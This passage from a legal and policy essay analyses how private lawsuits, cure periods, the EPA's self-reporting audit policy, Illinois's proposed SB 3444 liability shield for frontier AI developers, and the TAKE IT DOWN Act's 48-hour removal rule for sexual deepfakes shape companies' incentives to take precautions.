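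Some settlements have been that large. Kibby reports that T-Mobile set up a $350 million fund, which also covered victims outside California, and agreed to spend at least $150 million more on data security than it had budgeted. But the clothing company Hanna Andersson settled the first class action under section 1798.150 for $400,000, which is too little to persuade a company to buy a $5 million safeguard.

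### How courts have treated claimed cures

Order Express is a money transfer company that had more than 63,000 customers. According to the complaint against it, the company kept Social Security numbers and other data on an unencrypted network that outsiders could reach through the internet. In September 2022 it discovered a breach, and six gigabytes of customer data appeared for sale on the dark web. Eric Florence, a customer in California, sent the company a notice, and it replied that it had cured any violation by enhancing its security.

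In *Florence v. Order Express, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss Florence's claim. The judge quoted the new sentence and noted that Order Express had not explained how its improvements cured anything. Florence alleged that the company had neither encrypted his data nor deleted what it no longer needed.

Encrypting data after a breach protects it only from later thefts, so it is unclear why encryption would have cured this breach any better than other security measures. The judge also did not discuss whether it mattered that the breach happened before the statutory sentence took effect. Kibby thinks that better security can still cure incidents involving information that companies collected before 2023.

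A company cannot escape a lawsuit just by announcing a cure, either. *Year in Review* (Hassan, 2024) describes a case in which the insurance administrator Nonstop said it had cured the violation. The court let the victims continue their suit because their contrary account was still plausible despite this statement. Both judges ruled before either side had to prove anything, and Kibby found that every case that got past this stage had settled. No court had yet held a trial on what cures a breach.

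The notice requirement can jeopardize statutory damages for victims who sue too soon. A ransomware attack on the San Francisco 49ers football team in 2022 exposed data on nearly 21,000 people. According to the team's account in Quinn Emanuel's *49ers Case May Hint at Defensive Playbook* (2024), one plaintiff sued on the day he mailed his notice and another sued four days after mailing hers. In *In re San Francisco 49ers Data Breach Litigation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue but questioned whether the two plaintiffs could still claim statutory damages. The parties settled within two months.

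Courts disagree about late notices. Some have dismissed the claim for good, while others let the victim send a notice, wait 30 days and refile. Companies could once use the 30 days to cure the violation, but after most breaches they no longer can. The wait now mainly gives the two sides time to negotiate, yet a victim who sends the notice late may still lose her damages.

The private right of action may also cover more than theft by hackers. In March 2026, a federal court allowed a claim against PHH Mortgage over tracking tools on its website (JD Supra, *District Court's Ruling Could Signal New Wave of CCPA Litigation*). If other courts agree, they will have to decide whether removing a tracker cures the disclosures already made through it.

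### Illinois and the thumbprint at the amusement park

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act has been in force since October 2008. Before collecting someone's fingerprint, face scan or other biometric data, a company must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep them, and get the person's written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data.

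Under the Illinois statute *740 ILCS 14/20*, any person "aggrieved" by a violation can sue without sending a notice first. A plaintiff who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher. The company may also have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

| | California data breaches | Illinois biometric data |
|---|---|---|
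| When a company becomes liable | When poor security leads to theft or disclosure | When it breaks the rules on collecting, keeping or sharing data |
| Notice before a suit for statutory damages | 30 days | None |
| Right to cure | Yes, but better security after a breach does not count | None |
| Statutory damages | $100 to $750 per person per incident | $1,000 or $5,000 per violation |

In 2014, Stacy Rosenbach bought a season pass to the Six Flags Great America amusement park for her 14-year-old son, Alexander, who was going there on a school trip. When he came home, she asked for the paperwork, and he told her the park now did it all by fingerprint. According to the complaint, the park had scanned his thumb without telling the family in writing why it wanted the print or how long it would keep it. The complaint also says nobody had signed a release.

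In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that a person can be "aggrieved" under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, and so can sue, without any injury beyond the violation of their rights. An appeals court had ruled that such a "technical violation" was not enough. The Supreme Court noted that for more than a century, Illinois courts had counted people as aggrieved if someone invaded their legal rights, even if they lost no money. The act gives people the right to refuse before a company takes their biometric data. The court reasoned that a company that never asks takes away that right, so the violation is itself an injury.

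The rest of the opinion is about irreversible harm. The legislature had found that people can change a stolen Social Security number but cannot change their bodies, so they have "no recourse" once someone compromises their biometric data. The court concluded that the legislature wanted to prevent such losses by setting rules for companies and making them liable for breaking those rules even if no harm followed. This liability gives companies "the strongest possible incentive to conform to the law" before a problem arises that "cannot be undone". Making people wait for a further injury to sue would defeat that purpose, especially since private suits are the only way to enforce the act.

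This reasoning is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a fairly small penalty for a missing precaution could be as effective as a huge one after a theft. The Illinois act also requires no inspector, because employees and customers know whether anyone asked them to sign a form.

The signed consent form required by Illinois's biometric privacy act gives people a chance to refuse, and it may make a company ask whether it needs their fingerprints at all. But if everyone signs, the company stores the same fingerprints as it would have without the form, and a thief can still steal them. The act's rules on destroying old data probably do more to limit what a thief can take, but customers cannot easily see whether the company follows them.

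The court also thought that compliance "should not be difficult". On Eric Goldman's blog, *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm* (2019) objects that the court had no evidence for this. Six Flags could have given the boy a consent form to take home, but a photo service that recognizes faces has no practical way to get consent from strangers in the background of a picture. To comply, that service may have to stop recognizing faces.

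### Seventeen billion dollars for fingerprint scans

In 2004, the hamburger chain White Castle began requiring employees to scan their fingerprints to use a computer or see a pay stub. It did not get consent from Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, until 2018, according to Quimbee's *Cothron v. White Castle Systems, Inc*. She sued that year. In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the company violated the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act every time it scanned a finger without consent.

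White Castle had warned that as many as 9,500 current and former employees might then claim more than $17 billion, which it called "annihilative liability". That comes to about $1.8 million per employee, or roughly 1,800 scans at $1,000 each. Business Law Today's *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders* recounts that the argument did not persuade the court. Nixon Peabody's *Certain BIPA claims accrue with each collection* (2023) reports that the majority did say judges could award less, and that it asked the legislature to make its intentions clear.

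The threat of sums as large as $17 billion gives a company good reason to settle, although no court ordered White Castle to pay that much. Mintz (2023) puts the verdicts and settlements under the act in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Crowell & Moring's *Biggest Illinois Decisions of 2023* (2023) reports that a jury found the railroad BNSF liable for reckless or intentional violations, and that the judge later ordered a new trial on the amount of damages.

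Such enormous sums add little deterrence. A $10 million claim is already enough to make the owner of a restaurant chain pay for consent forms, and Shavell's point about judgment-proof companies means that damages beyond what the chain is worth add no deterrence, because it can't pay them. The ruling could even reward plaintiffs for delay. McGuireWoods' *The Door Opens for Astronomical Damages Under BIPA* (2023) points out that employees could let up to five years of violations accumulate before suing.

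In August 2024, Illinois limited damages so that a person whose fingerprint a company repeatedly collects by the same method can recover only once. On April 1, 2026, a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending when it became law, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. A company like White Castle, with 9,500 employees, would face $9.5 million for negligent collection or $47.5 million for reckless collection, and perhaps the same amount again for sending the prints to an outside vendor.

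That is still a strong incentive to use consent forms. If the chance of a lawsuit were only 1 percent a year, the expected cost of $95,000 would probably exceed the cost of the forms. But the limit removes a useful feature of the old rule, under which a company that had already scanned everybody without consent owed more each day it continued. Now scanning the same finger again adds nothing to the damages, unless the company continues so knowingly that a court raises them from $1,000 to $5,000. Legislators could restore some of the pressure to stop with a modest daily penalty that starts once the company knows about the violation.

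### Did companies act before anyone sued?

There is little direct evidence that the Illinois act changed companies' behavior before a lawsuit. White Castle's record is discouraging because it did not obtain Cothron's consent until ten years after the act took effect, the same year she sued. But during those ten years it was unclear whether employees could sue without a further injury, so the case is a poor test of the incentive that *Rosenbach* created in 2019.

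The number of lawsuits is also hard to interpret. Goldberg and Hansen's *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, cites nine biometric cases in Illinois in the year before *Rosenbach*, 134 in the year after and more than 200 in the year after that. Many companies were evidently violating the act when the court ruled. But the figures do not include companies that corrected their forms in time and never went to court, so they cannot show whether the threat of a lawsuit worked.

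In California settlements, companies have promised to use multifactor authentication, conduct risk assessments and add security staff. These measures help protect data from the next theft, but the companies promised them after a breach. To measure whether the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm, researchers would need to compare companies in California and Illinois with similar companies elsewhere before anyone sued them.

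### The dispute over private suits in AI law

Supporters of private suits first argue that there are too few public enforcers, as in Colorado and Connecticut. A private right of action lets a victim hire a lawyer who is paid only if they win, so the victim does not have to wait for an official to take up the case.

Victims may also discover a violation before any official does. Rosenbach learned about the thumbprint when her son came home without any paperwork. A woman may learn of a fake nude image of herself when a colleague sends it to her. After a data breach, though, the company usually knows first. Order Express discovered its breach in September and began telling customers in December, without mentioning that their data were for sale. A right to sue is more useful when the law also requires companies to tell victims promptly what happened.

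The consumer group PIRG, which supported Rosenbach in court, argues that individuals should be able to sue over biometric data because "you cannot cancel your face." This is a reason to enforce the law before any data leaks, but it does not by itself show that private lawyers should do the enforcing, because an inspector or a well-staffed attorney general could also act early.

Goldberg and Hansen argue that private lawyers look for small violations that affect many people, multiply the number of violations by a fixed sum and demand a settlement. One plaintiff sued more than 600 hotels over disability information on their websites without intending to stay at any of them. Lawyers sued Subway because some of its foot-long sandwiches measured eleven and a half inches. A defendant may settle even if it did nothing wrong, because winning can take years and cost millions. The size of the settlement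 then depends more on the number of possible plaintiffs than on fault.

They also cite a study of Illinois biometric cases in which plaintiffs received $506 on average and lawyers $11.5 million. This compares one person's share with the fees for a whole case. In a class of 50,000 people, $506 each would come to about $25 million. The $506 is also about half of the statutory damages for negligence, a respectable result for someone who has lost no money. The comparison does show that lawyers' fees depend strongly on finding large classes, which are not necessarily where the danger is greatest.

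AI developers also "cannot anticipate, let alone mitigate," every way in which a model may go wrong. A chatbot can give millions of different answers, and other companies may have modified it. If each bad answer carried $5,000 in damages, a careful developer might owe as much as a careless one. That is a good reason not to attach fixed damages to every error, but it is a weaker objection when the law requires a specific precaution, such as restricting access to model weights, because a developer can know whether it has taken that step.

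Goldberg and Hansen would leave fines to the government and limit private suits to compensation for real injuries. They say people can already seek that compensation under laws on deception and discrimination. They cite *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a woman who drives home near a reckless driver and arrives safely has "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit", but can sue if the driver hits her car.

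On a real road, however, the police can fine the reckless driver before a crash. Goldberg and Hansen would weaken this kind of early enforcement for AI. They want companies to have a chance to cure technical violations, and they oppose financial penalties unless someone used AI maliciously and caused specific harm. The developer with the poorly protected server acted carelessly, not maliciously, so under their proposal the state could not fine it even after a $2 billion theft. Victims could still sue, but they might never learn whose model the attackers used, and the developer might be unable to pay them.

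### AI laws that allow or refuse private suits

Legislators have mostly sided with the critics. Neither the Texas AI act nor Colorado's new one contains a private right of action. Goldberg and Hansen report that Vermont legislators began work on a 2025 bill, which the paper classes as AI regulation, by removing its private right of action. The year before, the state's governor had vetoed a privacy bill partly because it allowed private lawsuits, even though it would have allowed them for only two years and only against data brokers and large companies.

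California took a different approach in Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. People who suffer an injury from a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This is a compromise between the two positions because, as in Illinois, victims don't have to prove the size of their loss, but they do need an injury, as Goldberg and Hansen would want.

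New Jersey legislators are considering a chatbot bill, A5607, with damages of $5,000 per violation. According to EPIC's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, the privacy group supports the bill because it does not trust major chatbot providers to regulate themselves, and a critic warns of outsized litigation costs. In early November 2026 the bill still needed approval from the Appropriations Committee before a floor vote. If every message in a long conversation counts as a separate violation, New Jersey will repeat the problem Illinois had with fingerprint scans.

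### When the harm spreads to people nobody can list

Private suits work much less well after a theft of model weights than after a breach of customer data. A company that loses customer data has a list of the people it harmed, but a developer has no such list because the thieves can use the model against anyone.

A plaintiff in an American federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. After *TransUnion*, a plaintiff who faces only a risk of future harm can ask for an injunction but not for damages. State courts do not have to follow this rule, which is one reason the Illinois act has been so powerful.

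In the Order Express case, the judge accepted the loss of privacy from the data theft as an injury in itself. She also accepted the money and time that customers spent on credit monitoring, because the exposure of their Social Security and driver's license numbers created an imminent threat of identity theft. She did not accept worry about future fraud. She distinguished an earlier case against McDonald's, in which hackers had taken only contact details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Those customers could not establish standing through their spending on protection, because it was based on speculation about what strangers might do.

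Suppose thieves steal a model with strong hacking skills. A hospital that has suffered an attack has standing. A software maker that pays for emergency repairs before any attack is more like the Order Express customers if it can show that the thieves are already using the model against similar software. If it knows only that someone has a copy, a court may treat its spending like that of the McDonald's customers.

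The hospital would still have to prove causation. In the 49ers case, it was enough at the start to allege that the team had not encrypted the data that hackers took. The hospital would have to show which model its attackers used, and they are unlikely to say. The developer could reply that the attackers would have succeeded anyway with a model that is free to download. That reply becomes more convincing as open-weight models catch up with the stolen one.

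Fixed damages per person avoid some of these problems for stolen customer data, because the records name each victim. Proving more than a nominal loss for a whole class is still hard. In one breach case, a federal judge allowed class claims for nominal damages but not for other losses, and in July 2026 refused to add the cost of identity protection, according to Mealey's *Motion To Modify Class Certification Denied In Data Breach Class Action* (2026). For stolen model weights, a legislature would do better to set a civil penalty that the developer owes to the state, so that nobody has to identify the victims first.

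Before any theft, the hospital might ask a court to order the developer to secure its server. It would need a law that gives it that right, a substantial risk of harm to itself, and a way to find out that the server is poorly protected.

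## Safe harbors: the EPA's audit policy and Illinois's proposed shield for AI developers

An AI developer's own employees are usually the best placed to notice that its server is poorly protected. A safe harbor can give the developer a reason to look for such faults and report them. The EPA has offered one to polluters since 1995, and in 2026 an Illinois senator proposed a very different one for AI developers.

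### How the EPA's audit policy works

The EPA divides a civil penalty into two parts. One recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rule, which the agency calls the economic benefit. The other is punitive and depends on how serious the violation was. Under the EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), usually called the audit policy, a company that meets nine conditions owes none of the punitive part.

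| Condition | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | It found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for checking its own compliance |
| Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or court order required the check that revealed the violation |
| Prompt disclosure | It told the EPA in writing within 21 days |
| Independent discovery | It reported before an official, a citizen planning to sue or a whistleblower got there |
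| Correction | It fixed the violation within 60 days, or told the EPA that it needed longer, and remedied any harm |
| Prevention | It agreed in writing to take steps against a recurrence |
| No repeats | It had no similar violation at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern at its other sites in the past five |
| No grave harm | The violation caused no serious actual harm, cannot have presented an imminent and substantial danger, and broke no court order or settlement |
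| Cooperation | It gave the EPA the information needed to judge the other conditions |

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery still gets 75 percent off the punitive part of the penalty. If that part would have been $1 million, a company that found the violation in an audit pays none of it, and one that found it by chance pays $250,000. In both cases the EPA will generally not recommend criminal charges against the company, though it may recommend them against individual managers.

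A company with a right to cure can wait for the attorney general's letter before acting, but under the EPA's audit policy, a company that waits for officials to act loses the penalty discount. Both rules allow about 60 days to fix the violation, but the EPA counts them from the day the company discovers it. The company must also report the violation within 21 days of when any employee has reasonable grounds to think it may have occurred, so managers gain no time by keeping the news from their lawyers. The EPA can order a faster fix if public health requires it.

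The rule against repeat violations addresses a weakness of the Texas right to cure, which a company can use again for each new violation. Under the rule, a company that reports a fault, repairs it badly and finds it again eighteen months later has to pay the full penalty.

The audit policy's voluntary discovery condition limits the discount to violations found through checks the law doesn't require. If an AI law required developers to test their security every year, a rule copied from the audit policy would give no discount for faults found in those tests.

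### When the violation has already done serious harm

Suppose a state copied the audit policy into a law requiring AI developers to protect their model weights. The developer with the poorly protected server could audit itself, report the weakness, repair it and avoid punishment. But if thieves copied the weights first and did $2 billion of damage, the developer would owe the full penalty, no matter how quickly it reported the weakness. The discount therefore rewards finding the weakness before it causes harm, while a right to cure may forgive a company even after the harm is done.

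The exclusion also covers violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, even if nobody was hurt. This is harder to defend, because regulators most want to hear from companies that discover a dangerous weakness before anyone exploits it, and those companies cannot count on the reduced penalty. The EPA may still grant smaller reductions under its other policies to companies that acted in good faith, even after serious harm, but it does not guarantee them.

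By October 1999, about 670 organizations had reported actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. When the EPA revised the policy the following spring, it had never refused anyone the discount because of serious harm or imminent danger. Either companies were not reporting their most serious violations or the agency read the exclusion narrowly. An AI law could exclude only violations that have caused serious harm. A developer that reported a dangerous weakness before anyone exploited it would then still get the discount.

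### Paying back the savings

The EPA can collect the economic benefit of a violation even from a company that meets all nine conditions. Under the same rule, if the developer went a year without the $5 million safeguard and then found and reported the gap, it would have to install the safeguard and could also have to pay the $5 million it had saved. Under a Texas-style right to cure, it would only have to install the safeguard.

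The EPA compares the payment to the interest that taxpayers owe when they pay late. It also says that law-abiding companies need protection from competitors that cut their costs by breaking the rules. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) adds that without the payment, a company could break a rule on purpose, report itself and profit from the violation. The EPA does not have to collect the payment, however, and may waive small amounts.

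Paying back the savings from delay only makes delay as expensive as complying on time. The company still pays nothing for the risk that other people bore in the meantime, which for the unprotected server is an extra $40 million of expected damage a year. The punitive part of the penalty has to supply the rest of the incentive, so it matters how much of it a regulator waives.

In a 1994 model by Kaplow and Shavell, which Stafford summarizes, a discount for companies that report their own violations does not weaken deterrence if they pay what a violator that stays silent would pay on average. If the regulator catches one silent violator in ten and fines it $50 million, the fine for a company that reports itself should be $5 million. Companies then take as much care as before, and the regulator does not have to inspect those that have reported themselves.

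The EPA's complete waiver of the punitive part of the penalty is more generous than that. In another model in Stafford's summary, by Innes, low penalties for companies that confess can lead them to take less care in the first place. But more of them clean up the damage, because companies that confess always repair it, while those that stay silent repair it only if they are caught. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an oil spill, but for model weights a large discount makes sense mainly when a company confesses before a theft.

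### Whether companies that report themselves do better

Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the audit policy between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007). The study found that after facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act reported themselves, regulators scrutinized them less and their compliance records improved.

These firms' better records could partly reflect less frequent inspections, which find fewer violations. But *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that their environmental performance also improved, which is harder to explain by lighter scrutiny. The study concluded that the firms had deserved the lighter scrutiny. However, companies choose whether to report, and some that did may have been about to improve anyway.

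Stafford measured the reward for reporting a violation as the drop in a facility's chance of being inspected. Her data covered about 631,000 hazardous waste facilities, of which 325 had reported a violation in 2001. She estimated that reporting cut their chance of an inspection in 2002 by about four-fifths on average. Her statistical model allows for the possibility that facilities report because they expect an inspection.

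| Typical facility | Chance of inspection without a report | Chance after a report |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No violation detected in the past five years | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation detected | 15.33% | 0.08% |

In Stafford's data, facilities with poor records gained the most from reporting their own violations. Toffel and Short found the opposite for air pollution, where regulators reduced scrutiny most at facilities with clean records. This is more reassuring because it suggests that a bad record still counted against a facility after it reported itself.

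A company could abuse this reward by reporting something trivial to keep inspectors away from something serious. Stafford calls such reports "red herrings" and cites research by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that more than 90 percent of reported violations concerned paperwork. This does not prove that companies were hiding anything, and some did report more serious faults, such as missing pollution controls. But a developer could similarly admit that a safety report was late and avoid inspection for a year while its server stayed unprotected.

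Inspecting companies less often once they report their own violations lets a regulator concentrate on those that have not come forward, which helps when it has hundreds of thousands of sites to watch. With ten frontier developers, the benefit is small, and missing one weakness could cause very serious harm. An AI regulator should therefore lower the penalty for developers that report their own violations but keep inspecting them.

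Inspections also seem to prompt companies to report their own violations. Toffel and Short summarize earlier studies as showing that companies are most likely to report violations when they fear getting caught, for example after a recent inspection or prosecution. Stafford found that facilities that had not been inspected in the past five years, almost 90 percent of the total, were less likely to report. Not every study has found this link, but in a 1995 survey cited by the EPA, more than 90 percent of companies that audited themselves said one reason was to find violations before inspectors did.

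Few companies accepted the offer. In 2001, only about five in every 10,000 hazardous waste facilities reported a violation, while regulators detected violations at about 100 in every 10,000. An AI developer that expects no inspection would have even less reason to report its own violations.

### Illinois's shield for catastrophic harm

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have offered AI developers a different kind of protection. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. It would have applied to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs.

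Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the text of the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had

- published a safety and security protocol, a document on how it manages the risk of such harms,
- followed that protocol before it released the model, and
- published a report at release that summarized its risk assessments and what it did about the risks it found.

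A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If hackers directed a stolen model step by step in an attack on a hospital, the harm would probably fall outside this definition, so the shield would not protect the developer from the hospital's lawsuit.

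| | EPA audit policy | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company escapes | The punitive part of the government's penalty | Liability for critical harms |
| Effect of grave harm | The company loses the protection | The protection applies only to such harm |
| What the company must do | Find, report and correct a violation, and remedy the harm | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol before release |
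| Money saved by taking too little care | The EPA can collect it | The company keeps it |
| Who checks whether the company qualifies | The EPA, after the company reports | A court, after the disaster |

Because of the threshold, a careless developer could owe $900 million for a disaster that did $900 million of damage and nothing for one that did $2 billion. The bill removes liability only for harms above the threshold, which are the kind lawmakers usually cite to justify extra precautions.

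The comparison with the EPA's policy is a little unfair to the bill. Under that policy, the EPA forgives companies that have broken a rule, while SB 3444 would also protect developers that have broken none. Supporters can argue that nobody can foresee everything that millions of people will do with a general-purpose model, and that a jury may find any precaution inadequate after a catastrophe. With a safe harbor, developers know beforehand what standard they will be held to. It may also lead companies to publish safety plans they would otherwise keep private. The bill also accepts compliance with similar rules in other states, so developers need not write new documents for each state.

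PPC Land reports that critics called the bill unusually permissive. Developers that took reasonable care already have a good defense to a negligence claim, so the shield matters most to those that did not. A state can also require companies to publish their safety plans without shielding them from liability in return. The bill protects developers from liability for harms they should have foreseen as well as for unforeseeable ones, as long as they were careless and not reckless.

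OpenAI backed the bill in April. PPC Land described this as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills until then. OpenAI later said in writing that it did not support the shield. The bill would do very little without the shield, because it requires developers to publish their protocols and reports only if they want that protection.

On May 22, 2026, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. The same month, legislators passed a different AI safety bill, Senate Bill 315, which requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

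### Taking care or publishing a plan

A safe harbor that covers catastrophes is not necessarily a mistake. Its effect depends on what the developer has to do to earn it.

Suppose the developer with the poorly protected server has released its model as a hosted service. Thieves copy the weights, and the model helps someone build a chemical weapon that causes $2 billion in property damage, which makes this a critical harm. With full liability, the $5 million safeguard saves a solvent developer $40 million a year. Under SB 3444, the developer could publish a protocol that honestly describes its weak protections, and follow it. Unless a court considered those protections reckless, the developer would owe nothing, so the safeguard would save it nothing.

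If the safe harbor required the safeguard itself, a developer without the safeguard would face a 3 percent chance each year of owing $2 billion, or $60 million a year on average, while a developer with it would owe nothing.

| Rule | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Full liability, no safe harbor | $40 million |
| Safe harbor for publishing and following a protocol | $0 |
| Safe harbor for installing the safeguard | $60 million |

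A safe harbor with the right condition can therefore give a stronger incentive than full liability, as the negligence rule can. But the safeguard leaves a 1 percent annual chance of a theft, so victims would bear an average of $20 million of uncompensated damage a year. The developer would also have no financial reason to do more than the law requires. A further measure that cost $1 million a year and halved the remaining risk would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year, but the developer would save nothing by adopting it. Someone would also have to keep the list of required safeguards up to date.

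The audit policy avoids both problems because it reduces only what the company owes the government. People harmed by the pollution can still sue for their losses, and the company still has a reason to prevent them.

SB 3444 requires more than paperwork but less than care. A developer must follow its own protocol before releasing a model, so it would lose the shield if it promised strong security and did not provide it. But the protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, and the bill sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer can comply easily by promising little. The duty to follow the protocol also seems to end at release, although thieves can still steal a hosted model's weights after that. The developer need not publish anything new for a model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already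 evaluated.

The exception for recklessness covers the worst conduct, but it may also discourage testing, because a developer that tested less could more easily claim it didn't know about a danger. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that look for violations only if they also report and correct what they find. The Texas testing defense doesn't require companies to report and correct the problems they find.

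### Who checks

SB 3444 offers two shortcuts to the shield for a developer that has produced a suitable protocol. One is to agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act. The bill does not specify what happens to the shield if the developer then breaks those requirements.

The other shortcut is an agreement that lets a federal agency examine the developer's models for risks, such as cyber and biological ones, and release information about its evaluations of publicly released models. This is the best part of the bill, because somebody outside the company would examine the models. But the agency does not have to approve them, so a developer could get a bad result, release the model anyway and still claim the shield. The victims would have to persuade a court that releasing it was reckless.

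States have already tried giving companies immunity from civil penalties for violations they reported themselves. More than a third of the facilities in Stafford's data were in states with such laws. Some states also kept audit reports secret. The EPA firmly opposed both kinds of law, objecting that immunity stopped states from imposing penalties that fit the seriousness of a violation, and that secrecy could hide the cause and extent of the damage from the people harmed.

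Stafford's results support about half of this criticism. Immunity roughly doubled a typical facility's annual chance of making a report, but only from about 0.02 percent to 0.04 percent. Secrecy had no detectable effect on reporting, so the states that allowed it withheld information from the public for no apparent benefit.

SB 3444 would let a developer black out parts of its protocol and report to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Some redaction is sensible, since a full description of a server's defenses would help thieves. But the bill gives nobody the right to see the complete version before a disaster. The EPA handles the same conflict by not routinely asking for companies' audit reports, but keeping the power to demand one if it cannot otherwise tell whether a company qualifies for a reduced penalty.

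Checking a company's conduct takes more work than confirming that a document is on its website, and a legislature that wants to reward care has to fund the checks or make developers pay for them. For model weights, an outside tester could try to copy them before the service opens and again every few months. If the tester succeeded, the developer would have no safe harbor until it fixed the server and passed a new test.

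## Sexual deepfakes: removal within 48 hours of a complaint

Since May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required online platforms to remove a sexual image, whether a real photograph or an AI fake, within 48 hours if the person shown complains that they never consented to it. That is far shorter than the 60 days allowed in Texas and Colorado, but an image can reach a large audience before the victim knows it exists.

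### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act works

President Trump signed the act on May 19, 2025. One part makes it a crime to publish such images. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that the first person sentenced, James Strahler, received 15 years in prison for crimes that also included threats of violence. Another part, which platforms had a year to prepare for, covers websites and apps that mainly carry what their users post, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent.

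Removal takes four steps:

1. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request. According to the National Law Review, it must help the platform locate the image and include a brief good-faith statement.
2. The platform removes the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest.
3. The platform also makes "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies", in the statute's words as reproduced by PolicyRisk.
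4. If the platform fails to do this, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 per violation, as the FTC (2026) announced when enforcement began on May 19, 2026.

A cropped copy is not identical to the original. Many platforms find copies by comparing digital fingerprints of images, but *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can edit an image to avoid a match. The victim then has to find the new version and send another request.

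| | Texas AI act | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the clock | The attorney general | The victim |
| Time allowed | 60 days | 48 hours |
| Who must act | The company accused of a violation | The platform that hosts the image, whoever made it |
| When the violation occurs | Before the notice | When the platform misses the deadline |

A platform that removes a reported image on time has not violated the removal rule, even if the image had been online for a year, whereas a company that cures a violation has already committed one.

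Suppose a classmate posts a fake nude image of a student on Monday morning. She finds it on Thursday morning and complains at once, and the platform removes it on Saturday morning. The platform has met the 48-hour deadline, but anyone could see the image for five days. Li and colleagues cite research showing that online content peaks within 30 hours, so most of the people who will ever see the image may have seen it before she complains. Removal can still keep it from a future employer, but it does not delete the copies that her classmates have saved.

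### X before the act

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested how the social network X handled complaints about sexual deepfakes when no federal law set a deadline for removing them. They used AI to create nude images of five fictional women and posted 50 copies from ten new accounts. They reported 25 as copyright violations, which federal law requires platforms to remove promptly, and the other 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity.

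X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours, the fastest in about 13, and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. In the nudity group, it removed nothing in three weeks and took no action against the accounts. In a preliminary test, X did not remove duplicates of an image reported for copyright infringement, even when the same account had posted them.

The audit shows that X could remove nude images within a day and did so when the complaint had legal backing. Its lead author, Qiwei Li, concludes that "legal pressure works" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). The images averaged about eight views each, so the audit does not show how X would have treated a picture that was spreading quickly.

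Legal pressure worked less well elsewhere. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of copyright complaints about intimate images, found that web hosts removed only 4 percent of the reported addresses within 48 hours. The sites that victims reported most often were small. A fixed deadline is clearer than a duty to act promptly, but a small site in another country may ignore both.

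X now has a reporting option that names the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report a deepfake on all but Apple's App Store. Outsiders can easily check whether a reporting form exists, but someone would have to repeat the audit to learn whether X now removes the images on time.

### What the FTC has done

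The FTC began by sending letters. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the agency reminded Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others of their duties a week before the deadline. On May 20, a day after enforcement began, the FTC warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude.

In the letter, the FTC advises the company to comply immediately and to contact the agency within 48 hours to discuss its plan (template in FTC 2026). The letter resembles a cure notice, except that the FTC did not have to send it and can sue without waiting for an answer.

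The letters accuse the nudify companies of failing to offer victims a way to request removal. A company could fix that by adding a form to its website and keep producing fake nudes. But the FTC also reminded the companies that they are still subject to its general power over unfair business practices, which it used in 2018 against a site that published intimate images without consent.

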